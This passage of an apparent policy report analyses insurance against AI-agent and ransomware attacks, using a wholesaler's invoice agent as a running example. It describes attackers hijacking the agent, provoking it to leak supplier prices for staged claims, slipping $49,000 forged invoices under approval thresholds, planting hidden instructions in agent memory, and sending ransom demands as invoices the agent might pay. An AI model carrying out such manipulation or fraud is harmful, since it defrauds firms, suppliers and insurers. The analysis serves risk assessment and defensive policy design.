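An attacker who takes control of the agent can threaten to publish the suppliers' prices or halt the wholesaler's payments. The wholesaler then faces the same choice as a ransomware victim, so ransom cover can raise the ransom demanded and interruption cover can lower it, as in the bargaining model.

An invoice agent may make the policy easier to find. Security specialists advise firms to keep the policy off the network, but the agent has to read the premium invoice to pay it. The agent's records would probably show who insures the wholesaler and what the cover costs, though perhaps not the limits. The wholesaler can avoid this by paying its premiums by hand.

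An attacker who controls the agent may also be able to make more from theft than from a ransom. If the attacker can use the agent to send $3 million, theft brings in more than the $1 million that an uninsured wholesaler would pay to avoid the disruption, and the policy is irrelevant. But if the insurer has required a limit of $50,000 on the agent's daily payments, the ransom becomes the better option. The limit reduces the wholesaler's worst loss, but it also pushes the attacker towards a crime in which insurance matters. An insurer that limits what agents can pay should therefore review its ransom terms.

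### Manufactured claims

In a manufactured claim, someone provokes a failure to collect compensation for it. For example, the wholesaler's owner could have the agent pay $200,000 to an accomplice and then report a theft. Without insurance, the two would make no profit from the transfer. If the policy has a $20,000 deductible and 20% coinsurance, the insurer pays 80% of the remaining $180,000, so they make a profit of $144,000.

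Suppose that getting caught would cost the owner $1 million in penalties and lost business. The fraud would be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 12.6%. A $50,000 sublimit on fraudulent transfers would lower that threshold to 4.8%, so the insurer could deter the owner with much less investigation.

An employee who does the same thing without the owner's knowledge is an ordinary thief. The employee gains $200,000 with or without insurance, so the remedy is better payment controls.

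Suppliers and customers can manufacture claims for damages. A supplier might provoke the wholesaler's agent into disclosing the supplier's confidential prices to an accomplice, then sue the wholesaler over the leak. Deductibles and coinsurance don't reduce what the supplier collects, because the wholesaler pays those shares, but they give the wholesaler a reason to contest the claim. Insurance adds most to the supplier's gain when the wholesaler has few assets. If the wholesaler had $2 million in assets and no insurance, a supplier with a $5 million claim could collect at most $2 million. If the wholesaler had enough liability cover, the supplier could collect the full $5 million.

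Such a fraud could be hard to detect because the failure is real, and the logs would accurately record that the agent sent the prices to the wrong company. The insurer would have to establish who provoked the failure and whether the claimant was behind it. Records of the agent's inputs help because they also include any earlier unsuccessful attempts to provoke the failure.

Claimants in other fields seem to respond to visible insurance. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, cites Donelson, Hopkins and Yust's study of American securities lawsuits, in which courts dismissed a larger share of the lawsuits when companies had to disclose the premiums for their directors' and officers' insurance. We would expect this if plaintiffs used the premiums to choose whom to sue and so brought weaker cases. The memo also cites a RAND review in which 42% to 50% of minor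 car-injury claims lacked merit or exaggerated the harm.

The RAND figures don't compare insured with uninsured defendants, so they can't show that insurance attracted the claims. A weak or exaggerated claim is also very different from a staged one.

Some liability policies may make manufactured claims more profitable because defence costs count against the same limit as damages. If the limit is $1 million and a trial would cost $300,000, only $700,000 is left for damages, and the wholesaler pays anything above that. According to the memo, such terms often push an insurer that controls the defence towards settling early. A fraudster who expects this needs only a claim that would be expensive to disprove.

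A supplier can also learn about the cover without breaking into anything, because businesses often ask for a certificate of insurance before they sign a contract. The memo warns that firms may market their insurance as evidence that they are safe. Possible fraudsters could learn from such advertising that there is an insurer to pay them.

### The Binance theft and the late 2026 warnings

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a group linked to North Korea. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach the computers of two more engineers. He says no other step needed AI.

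Binance had no cyber cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Binance’s US$6.3bn hack began with a fake job offer*, so the attackers weren't after an insurer's money. It had been unable to get any, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited by 채 (2026) in *바이낸스, 63억 달러 털렸는데 사이버 보험은 없었다…자체 자금으로 95% 메웠다*, though Binance has not commented on its insurance. A typical policy might not have helped anyway. Traditional crime policies generally don't cover cryptocurrency, and cyber policies typically exclude lost or transferred funds unless the customer adds cover for digital assets, according to The Korea Times' *Binance's $6.3 bil. hack* (2026).

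Experts quoted in Claims Journal's *Binance $6.3 Billion Heist Prompting Closer Scrutiny By Insurers* (2026) say that no available policy could have covered a loss of this size and that many policies exclude state-backed attacks. The article doesn't link the attackers' choice of target to insurance.

The theft shows that attackers will work hard for several months to steal uninsured money, but it can't show that thieves are generally indifferent to insurance. It also shows that a firm's precautions can fail even when the firm has to bear the whole loss.

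Insurance might also affect a thief's gain by making victims slower to report a theft. Of the $6.43 billion that the analysis firm Elliptic counted as stolen from the exchange, about $2.85 billion, or 44%, was soon beyond the thieves' reach, 채 reports. Most of this was in stablecoins (tokens tied to an ordinary currency), which their issuers froze within an hour. After the 2025 theft from another exchange, Bybit, the frozen share was only about 3%. A wholesaler that expects its insurer to replace a stolen payment has less reason to call the bank within the hour. The insurer can counter this by making cover depend on prompt notice.

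Other prominent cases are even less informative about insurance for AI agents. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that the British engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after criminals impersonated its executives on video calls. The criminals deceived an employee, not an agent, although an attack on an agent could lead to much the same dispute over which policy should pay. Rosanes also mentions Wolf River Electric, a solar installer that is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements it alleges an AI search feature published. None of these cases shows an attacker choosing a victim because of its insurance, or provoking an agent to collect on a policy. Perdikakis's model and the laboratory game by Breig and colleagues include attackers who adapt to insurance, but both are about ransoms.

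Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said that AI was lowering attackers' costs but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organisations in several critical sectors since at least October. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI's notice names no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), so nobody can use it to check whether attackers favoured insured organisations. The notice recommends that a person sign off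 on payments, the precaution that would matter most to the wholesaler.

### Controls that every insurer requires

The Binance theft is likely to make insurers' requirements more alike. In the Reuters report republished by Claims Journal, the insurance lawyer Peter Hardy says that if the investigation identifies a specific flaw, other customers can expect their insurers to require a fix. Policies typically run for a year, so such a requirement spreads gradually as they renew. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, three quarters of customers may still lack the fix after three months, when attackers will also have heard about the flaw.

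When every insurer requires the same control, attackers know what to expect, but how much this helps them depends on the control. A thief who knows that the wholesaler's agent pays only the accounts on a fixed list still has to get onto the list. A thief who knows that all insured firms require human approval for payments above $50,000 will forge an invoice for $49,000. An insurer could give each customer a different threshold, or ask customers to review a random fifth of their smaller payments. With random review, ten forged invoices would have only an 11% chance of all escaping review.

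When more firms use the same control, criminals also gain more from finding a way around it. Suppose that finding one costs a criminal group $1 million and earns it an average of $5,000 from each firm that relies on the control. The group would lose $500,000 if 100 firms relied on it, but would make $4 million if 1,000 did. A requirement that worked well in a trial with a few hundred firms could work less well once the whole market had adopted it, so an insurer should keep measuring its effect.

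At present, though, common requirements probably do much more good than harm. The NCSC reports that attackers are succeeding with well-known weaknesses, which suggests that many firms still lack basic precautions and that keeping the list of precautions secret would protect very few of them.

### One weakness in a shared model

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expected companies to build most early agents on a few general-purpose models. Such agents share weaknesses even when their owners take different precautions. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a precedent. A faulty software update affected about 8.5 million devices, and CyberCube estimated that insured losses could reach $1.5 billion.

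That outage was an accident, but an attacker who discovers a weakness in a model can decide when to use it and begin with the richest victims. Thieves profit from such a weakness whether or not their victims have insurance. Insurance makes a shared weakness more valuable to people who manufacture claims, because anyone who learns how to provoke the failure can repeat it against every insured deployer that uses the model. Excluding failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues advise, would stop insurers from paying these claims, but it would also leave honest victims of the same weakness without cover.

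Insurers can limit the damage by warning customers after the first claim. How soon that claim arrives depends on the insurer's share of the market. If thieves choose at random among the firms that use the model, an insurer that covers a tenth of those firms receives its first claim after ten thefts on average, and one that covers half receives it after two. If the insurer then needs four hours to warn all its customers, about one more firm loses money in that time at a rate of five thefts a day, but 200 firms do if automated tools carry out 50 thefts an hour.

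A warning that a person has to read may therefore come too late. The FBI wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. An insurer could likewise require agents to suspend payments to new accounts as soon as the insurer sends an alert. A developer that hosts its own model can then fix the weakness for all users at once. Deployers that run their own copies of an open model would each have to install the fix.

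### Whether attackers will look up each victim's cover

For an extortionist already inside a network, the value of searching for the victim's insurance policy is the chance that the victim has ransom cover times the amount that cover adds to the ransom. Suppose a fifth of large firms have $0.5 million of ransom cover and no interruption cover, and that every large firm would pay $1 million without insurance. A search is then worth $100,000 per victim on average. Even a slow search by hand costs far less, which would explain why Conti was already telling its members to look.

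Attackers gain less from looking for a smaller firm's insurance policy. If a small firm would pay a $20,000 ransom without insurance, and there is a 5% chance that it has a policy that would add $10,000, a search for the policy is worth $500 on average. That might not justify a day of a skilled criminal's time, but it would justify an automated search that costs a few dollars. Cheaper automation is therefore most likely to change the ransoms of small firms, because their policies have not been worth looking for until now.

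A criminal's search for the victim's insurance details doesn't always hurt the victim or the insurer. A criminal who finds that the policy fully covers interruption but provides little ransom cover has reason to lower the demand, and the insurer can then reimburse a small ransom instead of paying for the whole interruption.

Insurance may matter less to criminals' choice of targets as attacks become cheaper. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds, earning $1.5 million from a firm with ransom cover and $1 million from a firm without it. An attempt then earns an average of $15,000 against the insured firm and $10,000 against the uninsured one. If each attempt costs $12,000, only insured firms are worth attacking. If automation cuts the cost to $1,000, both kinds of firm are worth attacking, and the criminal has less reason to find out beforehand which firms are insured.

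This holds only if criminals can handle every attack that is worth making. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises an article in The Hacker News, reports that people still pick the targets of automated attacks and supervise the tools. Someone who can supervise only ten attacks a month has good reason to pick the ten victims likely to pay most. The agency's own review, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, so attackers will presumably automate more of the targeting and supervision as soon as they can.

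Thieves who target invoice agents have little reason to look up a deployer's insurance cover, because it doesn't affect how much an agent can send. Automation could matter much more for manufactured claims, since software can search for insured deployers and try to provoke their agents. If an attempt has a 2% chance of producing a $10,000 settlement, it is worth $200 on average, which is too little to justify a day's work but enough to justify running a program that can make thousands of attempts. The most exposed insurers would be those that settle small claims without investigating them because an investigation costs more than the claim.

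## Deciding when an insurer should pay an attacker's demand

Paying an extortionist often costs the victim and its insurer less than refusing. *Ransomware* (Pain and Noordhoek, 2022), a report for an association of insurance companies, cites industry data showing that victims that refused to pay had interruption and recovery costs three to four times as high as those that paid. The comparison leaves out the ransom itself, and the two groups may have suffered different attacks, but it suggests why many victims pay.

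Suppose an extortionist demands $500,000 from the wholesaler, which would lose $800,000 by refusing and nothing beyond the ransom by paying. Paying saves the wholesaler and its insurer a combined $300,000, but it also gives criminals money and a reason to attack again. If each ransom dollar leads to a dollar of harm to later victims, paying costs $1 million in all, so refusing is better. An insurer with a tenth of the market might bear only $50,000 of that later harm, so it would still rather pay. Even if all insurers acted together, they would refuse only if their own customers suffered more than 60% of the later harm. Nobody knows how much harm a ransom dollar causes, and much of the disagreement about ransom cover is about that number.

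### Five ways to write the cover

The table shows how five rules apply to this $500,000 demand, assuming the policy fully covers interruption and recovery unless otherwise noted. It does not include what the criminal could earn by selling stolen data.

| Rule | This victim | Later victims | Criminal's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimburse any ransom | Recovers quickly | Face more attacks and higher demands | $500,000 |
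| Cap ransom cover at $200,000 | Refuses unless the demand falls to the cap | Face lower demands if criminals expect the cap | At most $200,000 |
| Reimburse only after recovery has failed | Loses some days trying | Gain from each payment avoided | $250,000 on average, if half of victims recover |
| Cover only recovery costs | Recovers more slowly, with its losses paid | Gain most, if criminals learn that such victims refuse | None |
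| Ban ransom cover by law | As above with recovery cover; otherwise pays its own ransom or bears the loss | Gain less if many victims pay for themselves | None, or whatever the victim will pay alone |

Covering only recovery costs makes this attack more expensive for the insurer, which pays $800,000 instead of $500,000. If 2% of its customers suffer such an attack each year, the break-even premium rises from $10,000 to $16,000. It would return to $10,000 if the change cut the attack rate to 1.25%. A small insurer can't expect to achieve that drop alone, because criminals who break in wherever they can won't know which insurer covers the victim.

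Dropping ransom cover might not save insurers much money. Pain and Noordhoek's report cites the insurer Corvus, where ransoms and negotiators' fees made up 30% of the value of ransomware claims in 2020. If more refusals to pay raised the other costs by over 43%, an insurer with the same mix of costs would pay out more than before.

In *From ransoms to ruin*, Ramjee and Leverett (2025) offer a different reason to drop the cover, which is that ransoms could bankrupt insurers. Classical solvency mathematics assumes that claims are independent and all follow the same probability distribution. They found that ransom payments are distributed differently for different types of ransomware, which breaks the second assumption. This shows that insurers need a better model, but not that ransoms are uninsurable. A sublimit would help, since a thousand claims of at most $200,000 each can't cost more than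 $200 million, though they could still all arrive at once.

### Making payment a last resort

Insurers often say they authorise ransoms only as a last resort, but MacColl and colleagues found that policies tend not to define what a victim must try first. An insurer that refuses to authorise a ransom on such vague grounds risks a lawsuit for bad faith. A former insurance executive said insurers feared those lawsuits more than paying any individual ransom, even when they suspected the money would go to a sanctioned group.

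How long a victim should hold out depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose the wholesaler would lose $200,000 in trade by spending five days trying to recover, and success would save it a $500,000 ransom. The attempt is worth making if it has more than a 40% chance of working. If each ransom dollar also leads to a dollar of later harm, the threshold falls to 20%. A rule requiring every victim to wait five days would therefore suit firms with usable backups but only add to the losses of firms without them.

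MacColl and colleagues want insurers to agree on minimum conditions instead. Before an insurer reimburses a ransom, the victim would have to check that the payment doesn't break sanctions, notify the police, and show in writing that it has exhausted the alternatives. It might also have to consult NoMoreRansom, a public project that offers free decryption keys. Clear conditions would give the insurer a firmer basis for refusing a claim than its own opinion of what counts as a last resort.

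MacColl and colleagues also recommend that victims and response firms give the insurer written records of their negotiating strategy and its outcome. Insurers could then see which tactics lower demands. The researchers would share these lessons only with trusted firms, because criminals would find the records equally useful.

Insurers can also influence negotiations by choosing which response firms to approve. The RUSI recommendations favour firms that regularly resolve attacks without a payment, work with the police and follow anti-money-laundering rules. At least one firm reportedly charges a flat fee for negotiating and a percentage of each ransom it transfers. At 5%, for example, it would earn $25,000 more if the wholesaler paid $500,000 than if the wholesaler refused. An insurer can easily prohibit such fees, but judging a firm by its record of avoiding payments is harder, because a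 firm can improve that record by turning away victims without backups.

### Bans on cover and bans on payment

A ban on ransom cover, unlike a ban on payment, leaves victims free to pay with their own money. In 2021 AXA voluntarily stopped selling new ransom cover in France but continued to cover recovery costs. France has since adopted a milder rule, which requires victims to report an attack within 72 hours if they want to claim on a cyber policy. In October 2024 Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, called for an end to ransom reimbursement, arguing that it fuels cybercrime. Nobody seems to have measured whether AXA's decision reduced attacks on French firms.

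Logue and Shniderman (2021), in *The Case for Banning (and Mandating) Ransomware Insurance*, propose a limited ban on reimbursing ransoms. It would expand American sanctions, which already forbid payments to listed groups, but would exempt payments made to prevent death or injury. They also consider requiring property and casualty insurers to cover the other costs of a ransomware attack while excluding the ransom. The two measures work better together. With a ban alone, a wholesaler without insurance for its recovery costs would still save $300,000 by paying the ransom with its own money. If an insurer covered those costs, the wholesaler would have no financial reason to pay.

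The exception for threats to life would give extortionists more reason to threaten patients, because hospitals would be among the few victims whose insurers could pay. But without the exception, a hospital that couldn't raise the ransom itself might have to put patients at risk to deter later attacks.

Most of the 15 insurers that Pain and Noordhoek consulted thought that a ban on payments or reimbursement would discourage some attacks, but they considered it crude. Victims might pay in secret, and criminals could then blackmail them over the illegal payment. Criminals might also turn to destroying equipment or injuring people. These are stronger objections to banning payments than to banning reimbursement, since a firm that may legally pay with its own money has less to hide. Small firms might also stop buying cyber insurance if it excluded ransoms, but most of the insurers expected it to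 remain valuable after a ban, as it has in Japan, where policies don't normally cover ransoms.

MacColl and colleagues oppose a ban on ransom cover partly because it would not affect most victims. In a 2023 British government survey, only 30% of businesses had any cyber cover and 7% had a dedicated policy. But in the Dutch cases that Meurs and colleagues studied, insured organisations were a fifth of the victims and paid about 70% of the ransom money. A ban could therefore reduce attackers' income by more than the share of insured firms suggests, though it would not remove all the money that insured victims pay, since many might have paid without insurance.

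Britain plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The proposals, published on 3 December in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), would also require medium and large organisations to report attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days. The ban is not yet law, and the government intends to include it in its National Security Bill.

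Martin (2026) notes in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the announcement left out an earlier plan to make other victims notify officials before paying. That plan would have let the government block payments that broke sanctions, which it can't do if it learns of them afterwards. Insurers could still require earlier notice in their own policies, as MacColl and colleagues recommend.

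The British plan is almost the reverse of Logue and Shniderman's exception, because hospitals would be among the first victims barred from paying. The government hopes that criminals will leave such victims alone, but criminals must first recognise them. Hospitals are easy to recognise, but the government does not intend to publish its list of critical infrastructure operators, so an attacker may not learn that a company can't pay until after locking its systems. That company would then have lost the option of paying without gaining any protection. The government is also offering £90 million of support, but to small and medium-sized businesses, not to the hospitals and councils that would most need to recover quickly.

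North Carolina and Florida already bar public bodies from paying ransoms, but there seems to be no careful study of the results. Simply counting attacks before and after a ban would not show whether the ban reduced them. If a state's public bodies normally suffer about 20 attacks a year, chance alone would bring the number down to 15 or fewer in about one year in six. Researchers would need several years of records from many states, including records of attacks that victims would rather not report.

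### What kidnap insurers do differently

Kidnap insurance is the closest precedent for covering ransoms without letting them rise out of control. Pain and Noordhoek summarise the economist Anja Shortland's account of how it works. Many companies sell the cover, but a few insurers at Lloyd's of London usually bear the risk. Their underwriters regularly discuss recent cases, including the ransoms, the length of the negotiations and the negotiators' performance.

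An insurer that agrees to an unusually high ransom may help its own customer, but it leads kidnappers to expect more from everyone else. Lloyd's can impose tougher standards on that insurer or exclude it from the market. The underwriters sometimes advise uninsured families for free, because a family that overpays also raises later demands. In the earlier example, such an arrangement would make each insurer consider more than its own $50,000 share of the later harm.

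Cyber insurers have found this hard to copy. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* found no consensus among them on how best to negotiate, especially over stolen data, and noted that the necessary institutions had not developed in their growing, competitive market. Kidnappings are also rarer and more local than ransomware attacks, so a small group of underwriters can follow them more easily. Logue and Shniderman suggest that a government regulator could coordinate cyber insurers instead.

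Kidnapping is also a better precedent for attacks that lock computers than for threats to publish stolen data, because a criminal can keep a copy of the data after being paid, unlike a kidnapper who releases a hostage.

The evidence on banning kidnap payments is mixed. Italy outlawed them in 1991, and many people credit the law for kidnappings levelling off afterwards. But families also stopped reporting kidnappings, so the official figures probably overstate the improvement. Because the law prohibited payments by families, we can't infer from Italy's experience what a ban on insurance alone would do. We also can't tell from Shortland's account how many kidnappings there would have been if Lloyd's had never insured against them.

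### When the attacker controls an AI agent

If an extortionist takes over the wholesaler's invoice agent and stops it from paying suppliers, the wholesaler can disconnect the agent, cancel its credentials and have clerks pay the bills. Suppose this costs $8,000 a day and rebuilding the agent takes 20 days. Refusing the demand then costs $160,000, so the insurer has no reason to reimburse a $500,000 ransom. The insurer could make these steps a condition of any ransom cover and pay generously for the clerks' overtime.

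Paying might not save even the $160,000. The attacker may have left hidden instructions in the agent's memory or settings, and ruling that out is harder than testing whether a decryption key unlocks files. The wholesaler would therefore have to rebuild the agent anyway before trusting it with money.

If the extortionist instead threatens to publish the suppliers' prices, the victim who pays gets only a promise not to publish them. MacColl and colleagues report that victims can't easily tell whether criminals have deleted stolen data, that paying reportedly makes another demand more likely, and that victims may still have to notify regulators and customers. In 2021 the meat company JBS paid $11 million to avoid potential risks to its customers, although it said the attackers had not compromised any data. An insurer therefore has good reason to cover legal advice and the suppliers' claims but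 not the payment for silence.

The agent might also pay the ransom itself. An extortionist could send the demand as an invoice for "data recovery services", and an agent with broad permissions might approve it before anyone at the wholesaler had decided whether to negotiate. A policy should require a named person to approve any ransom in writing, and until then the agent's list of approved accounts should block the transfer.

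A policy for a hospital whose agent schedules operations would need an emergency exception to any waiting period, because even a short delay might endanger patients if staff can't safely take over. The insurer could reduce the need for that exception by testing, before it sells the policy, whether staff can run the schedule without the agent.

### Whether to keep the policy secret

Security specialists advise firms to hide their insurance documents, and kidnap insurers usually keep a policy secret even from the people it covers. But in Perdikakis's bargaining model, a firm with full cover for business interruption and little cover for ransom does better if the criminal can read its policy.

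The criminal also has to believe the document. Every firm has a reason to plant a file on its network showing that it has no ransom cover, so a sensible criminal would suspect a fake. Even a genuine policy doesn't prove that the insurer won't agree to pay more later. The same folder may contain the firm's insurance application, with details of its revenue and security weaknesses. In 2021 some experts doubted that criminals would read long policies to work out what was covered, but a language model can now do that in minutes.

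Most firms should therefore follow the usual advice and keep the details of their insurance secret. If insurers or regulators want criminals to know that ransom cover is small, they can publish a limit for the whole market without revealing any particular firm's cover. The wholesaler should store its policy where neither its agent nor an intruder can read it. It should also keep at least one copy on paper, because it will need the insurer's emergency number if its computers are locked.

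## Designing a compulsory insurance rule for AI harms

If insurance is voluntary, firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause, such as the wholesaler with $2 million in assets, tend not to buy it, and their victims go unpaid. Compulsory insurance would give victims an insurer to collect from and make the firms pay, through their premiums, for harm they could otherwise leave to others.

But insurance at a flat premium wouldn't make such firms more careful, and it could make richer firms less careful. Legislators therefore have to decide who must insure, against what, for how much and with whom.

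### Who is liable in the first place

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that a mandate achieves little if the law doesn't hold AI companies responsible for harm. Insurers would then have few claims to pay, and premiums would no longer reflect the risk.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. It also says that American courts have few precedents on whether the developer or the deployer should pay for harm caused by an agent, or on how careful a developer must be. An insurer covering the wholesaler would therefore have to guess how much of a loss it could recover from the developer.

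Several proposals in Congress would make the answer clearer:

- The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would allow federal product liability claims against both developers and deployers, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give both groups a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
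- A Senate draft from September 2026 combines a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, reports Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

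All four were still proposals in October 2026. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Other measures concern safety plans and audits. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists AI safety laws enacted in New York and Illinois, and a Virginia measure on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify AI developers. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would make large developers publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July and would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

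In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adding an insurance requirement to that bill, which Weil says would take only an amendment. Under the bill, developers would choose and pay their verifiers, giving the verifiers a reason to be lenient. An insurer would have a reason to be careful, because it would have to pay for the damage if it approved a dangerous developer. Weil also opposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits, as California's failed SB 813 would have done. Such protection would undermine an insurance mandate by removing the liability that the insurance is supposed to cover.

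The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, interprets both as attempts to help victims who struggle to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. Tran also warns that national liability rules work poorly for AI when the developer, the deployer and the victim are in different countries. An insurance mandate would have the same problem unless it applied to foreign firms selling into the country.

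### Fault or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a victim must prove that the firm was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that this leaves out much of the danger. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would likewise ask whether a developer ran the usual tests before releasing a model, even if those tests were inadequate. Weil would therefore hold developers of the most capable models strictly liable, as the law does with people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite.

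Trout gives a further reason for strict liability, based on the insurer's incentives. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering the whole industry could therefore reduce claims by keeping the usual standard of care low, and might even avoid safety research that would raise it. Under strict liability, a low standard wouldn't help the insurer, because its customers would owe the damages anyway.

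The tort scholar Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability could leave victims worse off as a group. In an abstract posted by Robinette, he observes that many victims already have insurance, such as health insurance. Strict liability makes businesses insure the same injuries again and pass the cost on in their prices. If it prevented $10 of harm per customer each year but added $15 to what each customer paid for overlapping insurance, customers would be $5 worse off even though the products were safer.

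Geistfeld's argument is strongest for ordinary injuries, such as a patient harmed by a hospital's scheduling agent. It is weaker when a supplier has no insurance against an unpaid bill, or when a disaster would overwhelm the victims' own insurers. The argument also concerns the liability rule rather than the duty to insure, so a legislator who accepted it could still require firms to insure against liability for negligence, though victims would often struggle to prove negligence.

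### Separate rules for developers and deployers

A few rich companies make the most capable models, so an insurance mandate for them would mainly address overconfidence and the race for customers, not insolvency. A regulator could read every policy. There are far more deployers, too many for a regulator to review each policy, and many are small enough that insolvency is a concern. Compliance could also be low. In Shenzhen, only about half of the factories covered by the pollution insurance mandate obeyed it.

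Trout compares two insurance mandates for AI. The broad, shallow one would require many developers and deployers to insure against all sorts of harm, with coverage limits of around $100 million. Insurers could probably supply this cover, but Trout expects them to exclude catastrophes if allowed, put little effort into each customer, and set prices only as claims come in. The largest AI companies would insure through their own subsidiaries. Trout concludes that this mandate would do little to reduce harm.

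Trout prefers a narrow, deep mandate. Only developers of the most advanced models would have to carry insurance, and only against specific catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer that it didn't own, and the insurer couldn't exclude the named catastrophes. Trout's employer, AIUC, would probably gain more customers from a broad mandate, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain this preference.

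*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) makes a stronger case for including deployers. Its model is the shipowners' clubs, mutual insurers that date from 1855 and now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The paper proposes compulsory pools in finance, healthcare and human resources for both AI vendors and deployers above a certain scale. An organisation that used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year might have to join, for example. Contributions would depend on scale and safety practices, and a pool could suspend members whose practices fell short.

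| | Trout's broad mandate | Trout's narrow mandate | Afroze's pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers | Large vendors and deployers in three sectors |
| Harms covered | A wide range, with many exclusions | Named catastrophes | A wide range, including discrimination and privacy |
| Amount | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more | Up to $50 million from each pool, then shared layers |
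| Insurer | Almost any, including the firm's own subsidiary | A mutual or a pool of insurers | A mutual for each sector |

None of these would do much for the wholesaler's suppliers. The narrow mandate would exclude the wholesaler, and the wholesaler probably falls outside Afroze's three sectors. Even the broad mandate might not help the suppliers, because a liability policy usually pays damages for harm, and they would be owed an ordinary debt for goods. The wholesaler can't pay that debt because a thief has taken its cash.

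A mandate meant for this case would have to require insurance that covers money stolen through the agent and pays the people the firm owes. Legislators could apply it to firms whose agents can move more than, say, $1 million a day that belongs or is owed to others. A wholesaler could then avoid the requirement by lowering its agent's payment limit, which would also reduce the harm a thief could do. The firm's bank could check for proof of insurance before letting an agent make larger payments, so the regulator wouldn't have to find every deployer.

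### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power is the closest precedent for Trout's narrow mandate. In the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not sell enough of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to carry insurance and limited their liability.

The US nuclear insurance system has two layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total coverage at about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

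Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. They can be required to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the maximum would take nearly seven years. Victims of a large accident might therefore wait a long time for some of their compensation.

The scheme has never had to use this second layer. Its biggest test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the insurers had money available for families by the time the governor recommended that some of them leave. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

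American Nuclear Insurers, the single pool of insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for weaknesses. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the government regulator's safety findings, which suggests that an insurer can tell safer sites from riskier ones without a long record of disasters. But reactors change slowly, and the regulator also inspects them. An insurer of AI developers would have to judge systems that change much faster, perhaps with less help from the state.

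### How much cover to require

The minimum has to be high enough to affect the firm's choices. Suppose the $2 million wholesaler's agent can still lose $10 million, and a mandate covers the resulting debts to suppliers. The insurer verifies care and charges exactly the expected claims. The wholesaler then chooses as follows:

| Minimum cover | Available to suppliers after a theft | Care with a verified premium | Care with a flat premium |
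|---|---|---|---|
| None | About $2 million | None | None |
| $1 million | About $3 million | None | None |
| $4 million | About $6 million | Basic | None |
| $8 million | About $10 million | Strong | None |

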